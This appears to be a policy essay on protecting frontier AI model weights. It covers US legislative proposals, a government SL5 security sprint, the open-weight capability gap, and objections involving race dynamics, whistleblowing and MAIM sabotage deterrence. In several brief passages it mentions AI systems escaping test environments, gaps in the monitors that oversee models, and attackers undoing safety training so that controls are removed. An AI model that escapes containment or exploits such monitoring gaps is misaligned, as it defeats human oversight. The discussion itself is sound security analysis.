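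*Reviews before release.* Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. These tests would show how dangerous a stolen model might be, but not how easily someone could steal it.

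*Emergency shutdown.* Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This could help with an AI system that had escaped its test environment but was still running on its developer's chips. It would not stop a stolen copy running in another country.

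*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to basing the protection required for a model on how dangerous it is. Government experts would sort models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities and pathogens, and set the safeguards for each level. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. A company could no longer decide for itself both how dangerous its model was and how much protection was enough.

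### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is based on the fact that nobody can yet provide SL5 protection. If a law required it tomorrow, the only result would be that every frontier company broke the law. He wants the government to spend two to three years developing the missing tools, so that companies or government agencies could use them quickly if models became important enough. The White House would coordinate the work.

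| Need | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA and DARPA (the military's research agency) | Audit the code AI companies rely on, rewrite weak parts, and make mathematical proofs of correctness easier to use |
| Hardware | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Fund tamper-resistant components and confidential computing |
| Supply chain | Commerce Department | Trace components from factory to data centre |
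| Vetting | CISA and the agency that handles military clearances | Design background checks that don't slow hiring too much |
| Counter-intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Warn companies of plots and speed up clearances for key staff |
| Test attacks | NSA, CIA and the military's Cyber Command | Attack important AI systems every three months |
| Buildings | Department of Defense or Energy | Build small secure data centres, then full-sized ones |

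The test attacks would go well beyond an ordinary security check. Government teams would start with an employee's login details, use zero-days, break into buildings and deceive staff. Companies would have to repair serious weaknesses quickly. The tests would provide the evidence that RAND's SL5 benchmark lacks.

The first secure data centres would only run models, which requires far fewer chips than training them. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The full-sized centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and outside partners would help run them, as they do with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

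Vetting may require new laws as well as new procedures. The SL5 Task Force had already identified state employment laws as an obstacle, and Nevo suggests exceptions like those for nuclear plants. If the sprint began in early 2027, it would end in 2029 or 2030, at least a year after OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. Some of the help, such as sharing warnings about spies, could start much sooner because it doesn't require construction.

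Think tanks have been asking for government involvement since at least the start of Trump's second term in January 2025, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called for better protection for data centres and high-risk models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November. They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". They address the president, who can direct intelligence agencies and write conditions into government contracts without waiting for Congress, although Congress would have to fund a project costing tens of billions.

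### Promises, rules or government protection?

Voluntary standards work best where they suit the companies. A developer benefits from hearing about a threat or letting skilled testers find a weakness before a spy does, and it can usually adapt faster than a legislature. It has much less reason to accept an isolated building or slower research if its competitors don't do the same. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic changed protection against states from a planned standard to a recommendation for the industry.

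Binding rules would spread the cost of security across competitors, but only those within the regulator's jurisdiction. Rules can also become outdated, since a threshold based on training operations will miss capable models as training gets more efficient. A company may also satisfy a checklist and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". A rule that required companies to withstand realistic test attacks would partly answer this objection, because it would be based on results. Enforcing it would require inspectors with rare skills, whom AI companies can pay far more than a government can.

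A government can provide protection that no company can buy, including secret intelligence about foreign spies and the prosecution of leakers. But its protection isn't reliably better. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A central file on every researcher with access to frontier models would be an obvious target for similar theft. Government protection would also give officials more power over the technology, and public money could subsidise companies that can afford much of their own security.

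Companies could reasonably pay for defences against criminals and ordinary insiders, which are already on the market, while the government supplied intelligence and test attacks. Rules could then require stronger protection as it became available. This approach would avoid requiring defences that do not yet exist, but it would leave the most capable models exposed to theft by leading states until research on those defences was finished. A government that considered such a theft catastrophic would also need the power to delay training of the next model, which no law now in force clearly provides.

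## Could stronger security be pointless, or even raise the risk?

Some critics argue that stronger security would achieve little, because models as good as the guarded ones soon become free to download. Others think it would do harm by speeding up the race to build powerful AI, slowing safety research, concentrating power or making conflict between great powers more likely. These objections do little to weaken the case for keeping criminals and disloyal employees away from frontier models, but they are stronger against security that would also keep out the most capable states.

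### Open-weight models a few months behind

If a company perfectly protects the weights of its best model and a competitor publishes those of an equally good one four months later, the security has delayed attackers' access to that level of capability by four months. The value of protecting weights therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes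 a better open model.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had at first shared only with selected security partners. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was broadly unchanged. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before Kimi's weights.

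| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General | Various | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, late 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months at release |

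A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot released its weights. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% in a British and American hacking study, where the top American models averaged 76.2%.

The gap gives people defending other computers time to prepare. Maintainers have been fixing about 90 a month of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports. At that rate, they would fix 360 to 630 in 4 to 7 months, but more than 4,400 are waiting. A few months may help even less in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, whereas building defences would take years even in the best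 case.

A few months could matter a great deal once AI systems do most AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows 18 months to get from automated engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists, and a gap of 4 to 7 months would be between a fifth and two fifths of that time. A thief who copied a model before its release could gain more than the measured gap, because Raschka starts counting when a closed model becomes available to the public.

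Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, closer than they could get with their own chips. If he is right, making distillation and theft harder would lengthen the American lead.

Guarding one company's weights does not help once another company publishes an equally dangerous model. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that developers publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They admit that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

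The existence of open-weight models is a poor reason to leave frontier models unguarded, but it should affect what security people build. The strictest protection should go to unreleased models and those that can automate research, where a few months' delay helps most. Defenders also need the money and staff to use that time, because otherwise the delay only postpones the harm.

### The July 2026 letter for open weights

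Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, urges American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the signatories wanted to prevent limits imposed in the name of safety, and considers that reasonable after what the government did to Claude Fable 5.

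The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is true, but it isn't a good argument for publishing a dangerous model. At worst, a breach gives everyone the weights, and publishing them does the same. Better protection for closed models would address the risk of breaches.

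Their better argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that no supplier can withdraw. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

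Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Tests could settle part of the dispute by showing, for example, that a model's ability to find software flaws is safe to release but its ability to design viruses is not. They would have to cover Chinese developers too, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

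### Does security make the race worth winning?

In *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan suggests that securing AI companies could make things worse. If anyone could easily steal any model, he argues, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so AGI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy. But the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else if theft were impossible, which would create a huge incentive to race. Jordan infers from these extremes that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive, because fewer rivals can steal the winner's model.

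A world without security might not be as calm as Jordan supposes. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can already download what a thief would steal, yet these companies keep training new ones. Jordan finds investment in open models mysterious. He also notes that, by his reasoning, nobody should be investing in AGI while states can steal it, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round.

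Part of the answer is that a thief doesn't always take the developer's customers. In an invented example, a new model is worth $20 billion to its developer if anyone can copy it, $150 billion if only foreign intelligence agencies can, and $200 billion if nobody can. Most of the commercial incentive then comes from keeping out criminals and competitors, which the leading companies already do fairly well. Keeping out foreign intelligence agencies as well would raise the model's value by a third.

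The last step could matter much more to governments. A country that wants AI for military superiority gains little from it unless it can keep its main rival from getting a copy. Jordan's argument is therefore strongest for state-proof security in a national race.

Strong security can also slow the race. A developer with a secure lead has more time for safety work, and a rival that can't steal its research has to do its own, which takes longer, although the rival may also decide to spend more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it is hard to say whether security strong enough to keep out states would speed up the race overall.

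Jordan leaves misuse out of his argument and says that people who mainly worry about it have a much stronger case for security. His objection therefore gives companies no reason to neglect security against criminals or insiders who might post weights online. The best response to his objection to state-proof security is to combine such security with some way of limiting the race. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An international agreement to pace development would itself need good security.

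### The cost to safety research

Security strong enough to withstand state attackers might slow safety research more than it slows work on new abilities. Much current safety work consists of giving the newest model difficult tasks, watching how it behaves and looking for gaps in the systems that monitor it. This requires many people and many experiments on the model that security would restrict. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may need to export large amounts of data, which could reveal the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to consult and less freedom to use the strongest models as assistants.

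Suppose a company can spend six months on safety work if nobody steals its model, but only one month if someone does. Suppose also that better security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. The expected time for safety work rises from 3.5 months to 5.5, but the company gets more done only if the security rules slow that work by less than about 36%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the slowdown. Still, security rules could slow a company's work so much that it keeps its lead but does less safety research than before.

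Strict rules can even weaken security. A company that stops using outside software has to write its own replacements. Thousands of organisations use a popular program and report its faults, but a new internal tool may have many flaws that nobody has found. AI can help look for these flaws, but a company that replaced everything at once would have a lot of new code to check.

Stronger security would probably hurt outside researchers the most. METR could examine four companies' internal models in early 2026 only because the companies gave it access, and a strictly isolated network would make such access harder to provide. Open-weight models are a partial substitute, and AISI uses them for some research that requires access to weights. But a weaker open model may not have the fault researchers are looking for in the newest closed model.

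A company that prevented theft could still be sabotaged through the outside data it needs, and sabotage might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If safety training worked well enough that the company trusted a model and removed some of the controls around it, an attacker who secretly undid that training would meet little resistance. Security that kept out most attackers would still reduce the number of possible saboteurs.

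Companies could respond to this objection by letting outside researchers use the isolated rooms and checked programs that RAND suggests at SL3, and by putting safety experiments ahead of product work in the approval queue. They should also check incoming data and keep monitoring models that appear safe, because spending the whole security budget on stopping outbound copies would leave the other route open.

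### Secrecy, vetting and power

A company with the strictest security would decide who may know about its most capable model, watch those people closely and restrict what they do after they leave. These measures could also stop an employee from telling outsiders that executives were hiding a danger, or that a government was using the model against its political opponents.

The chance that someone reports serious misconduct on a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 1,000 people know and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If only 50 know, the chance falls to 22%. Fifty is the most people RAND would let work directly with the weights at SL3. Vetting could lower the chance further by screening out people with strong loyalties outside the company.

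The open-weights letter that Microsoft published also warns against leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. In Jordan's scenario of a world without theft, power could become even more concentrated, with one company or country dominating everyone else. Some people might therefore see weak security as a safeguard against tyranny, because theft would stop anyone from keeping a monopoly on the technology.

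Theft is a poor safeguard, though, because it gives the model to whoever is best at stealing. That usually means the intelligence agencies of powerful states, which have no duty to share it with the public. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or deeply repress its own people. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security service. Weak security at American companies would make that easier.

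Security can also restrain the people in charge. Rules that require two people to approve access to a model's weights, and records that nobody can alter, make it harder for an executive to use the model secretly. Anthropic recommends, for the same purpose, that the strictest controls apply even to a company's chief executive.

A company can keep its weights secret without keeping its conduct secret. A whistleblower would need to send out a few pages of evidence rather than two terabytes of weights, and those pages would fit through even a tight limit on outbound data. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Employees of a classified government project would need to be able to report to inspectors or legislators with the right clearances.

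The danger of concentrated power therefore mainly affects who should control the security system. The locks and encryption could stay the same, but outsiders should be able to inspect the records, and no single company or official should be able to use the most capable models unobserved. Few existing plans let anyone outside the company inspect those records.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states should be able to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. A country racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could lose control of the system or use it against them. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds.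 If every country expects such sabotage, all should be deterred from racing ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what AI company security designed to keep out states would prevent if it worked.

| Step | Examples | Would strong security stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Mostly |
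| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Mostly |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, attacking power plants through their computers | Partly, since power plants are outside the company |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | No |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening unrelated targets | No |

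The paper argues that no country could fully protect a large AI project. Missiles can reach data centres above ground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise the project. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. The paper recommends formal understandings not to fortify data centres, comparing them to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

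Security strong enough to keep out states could upset this balance, but it wouldn't protect a data centre from bombs. A government that could no longer spy on a rival's project or secretly spoil its training would have to either accept the danger or attack openly, so war might become more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to physical ones.

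The main criticisms of the idea concern the comparison with nuclear weapons. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, but a breakthrough in training methods might involve no visible change to the computers used. AI also improves gradually, so each step may seem too small to justify an attack. Destroying a data centre would delay a project, but its researchers could resume work if they had copies of the weights and enough chips elsewhere. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre may not be believable, since carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

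Deterrence also requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, but some of the cyberattacks proposed in the plan would look like ordinary training failures. A company that mistook an attack for bad luck would try again. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on the steps of the ladder and to allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. These measures would help, but they require some of the trust and negotiation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

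A company also can't leave weaknesses that only responsible governments can exploit. A flaw that lets Chinese intelligence spoil a training run might let a criminal steal the weights, or help an AI agent escape. Inspection seems a better way to reassure a rival than poor security. Governments could protect weights strongly while keeping data centres above ground and away from cities, as the paper recommends, and letting inspectors see what kind of training takes place.

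If deterrence by sabotage works, it could reduce the risk of extinction more than security would. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control if AI systems developed their own successors at full speed, so they value anything that delays this. If deterrence fails, a country that left its projects vulnerable would have made theft easier without stopping the race. This is a serious objection to securing data centres against states, but not to preventing terrorists or criminals from stealing weights.

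### The charge of self-interest

AI companies may profit from warnings about AI. In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from free competitors. Amodei replied that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Some of the measures he supports, such as action against distillation, would also help Anthropic's business.

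The other side has commercial interests too, so such interests are a poor guide to who is right. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and many of the smaller signatories of the July letter build products on models they did not have to train. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed late, although, like Anthropic, they still depend on selling access to closed models.

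A particular rule may benefit some AI developers more than others. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors.

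Security rules could favour large companies even if nobody intended it. If security that could keep out state attackers cost $1 billion a year, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while one with sales of $2 billion would spend half. Legislators could reduce this effect by applying the strictest rules only to models above a certain level of ability, and by letting smaller developers rent space in a secure government data centre. These effects on cost and competition do not change whether a stolen model would be dangerous.

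A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from ordinary security. The largest appeals of 2026 don't mention extinction, so they show little sign of this. Many of the security measures recommended by people worried about extinction, such as limiting access and monitoring what leaves the network, also protect against common criminals.

The complaint is stronger when applied to AI companies. Shielding server racks against radio leaks would not have stopped the contractors who accessed Claude Mythos Preview or the small security firm that broke into OpenAI. Companies still have to plan special buildings and chips years ahead, but most of today's staff and money should go to fixing simpler weaknesses first.
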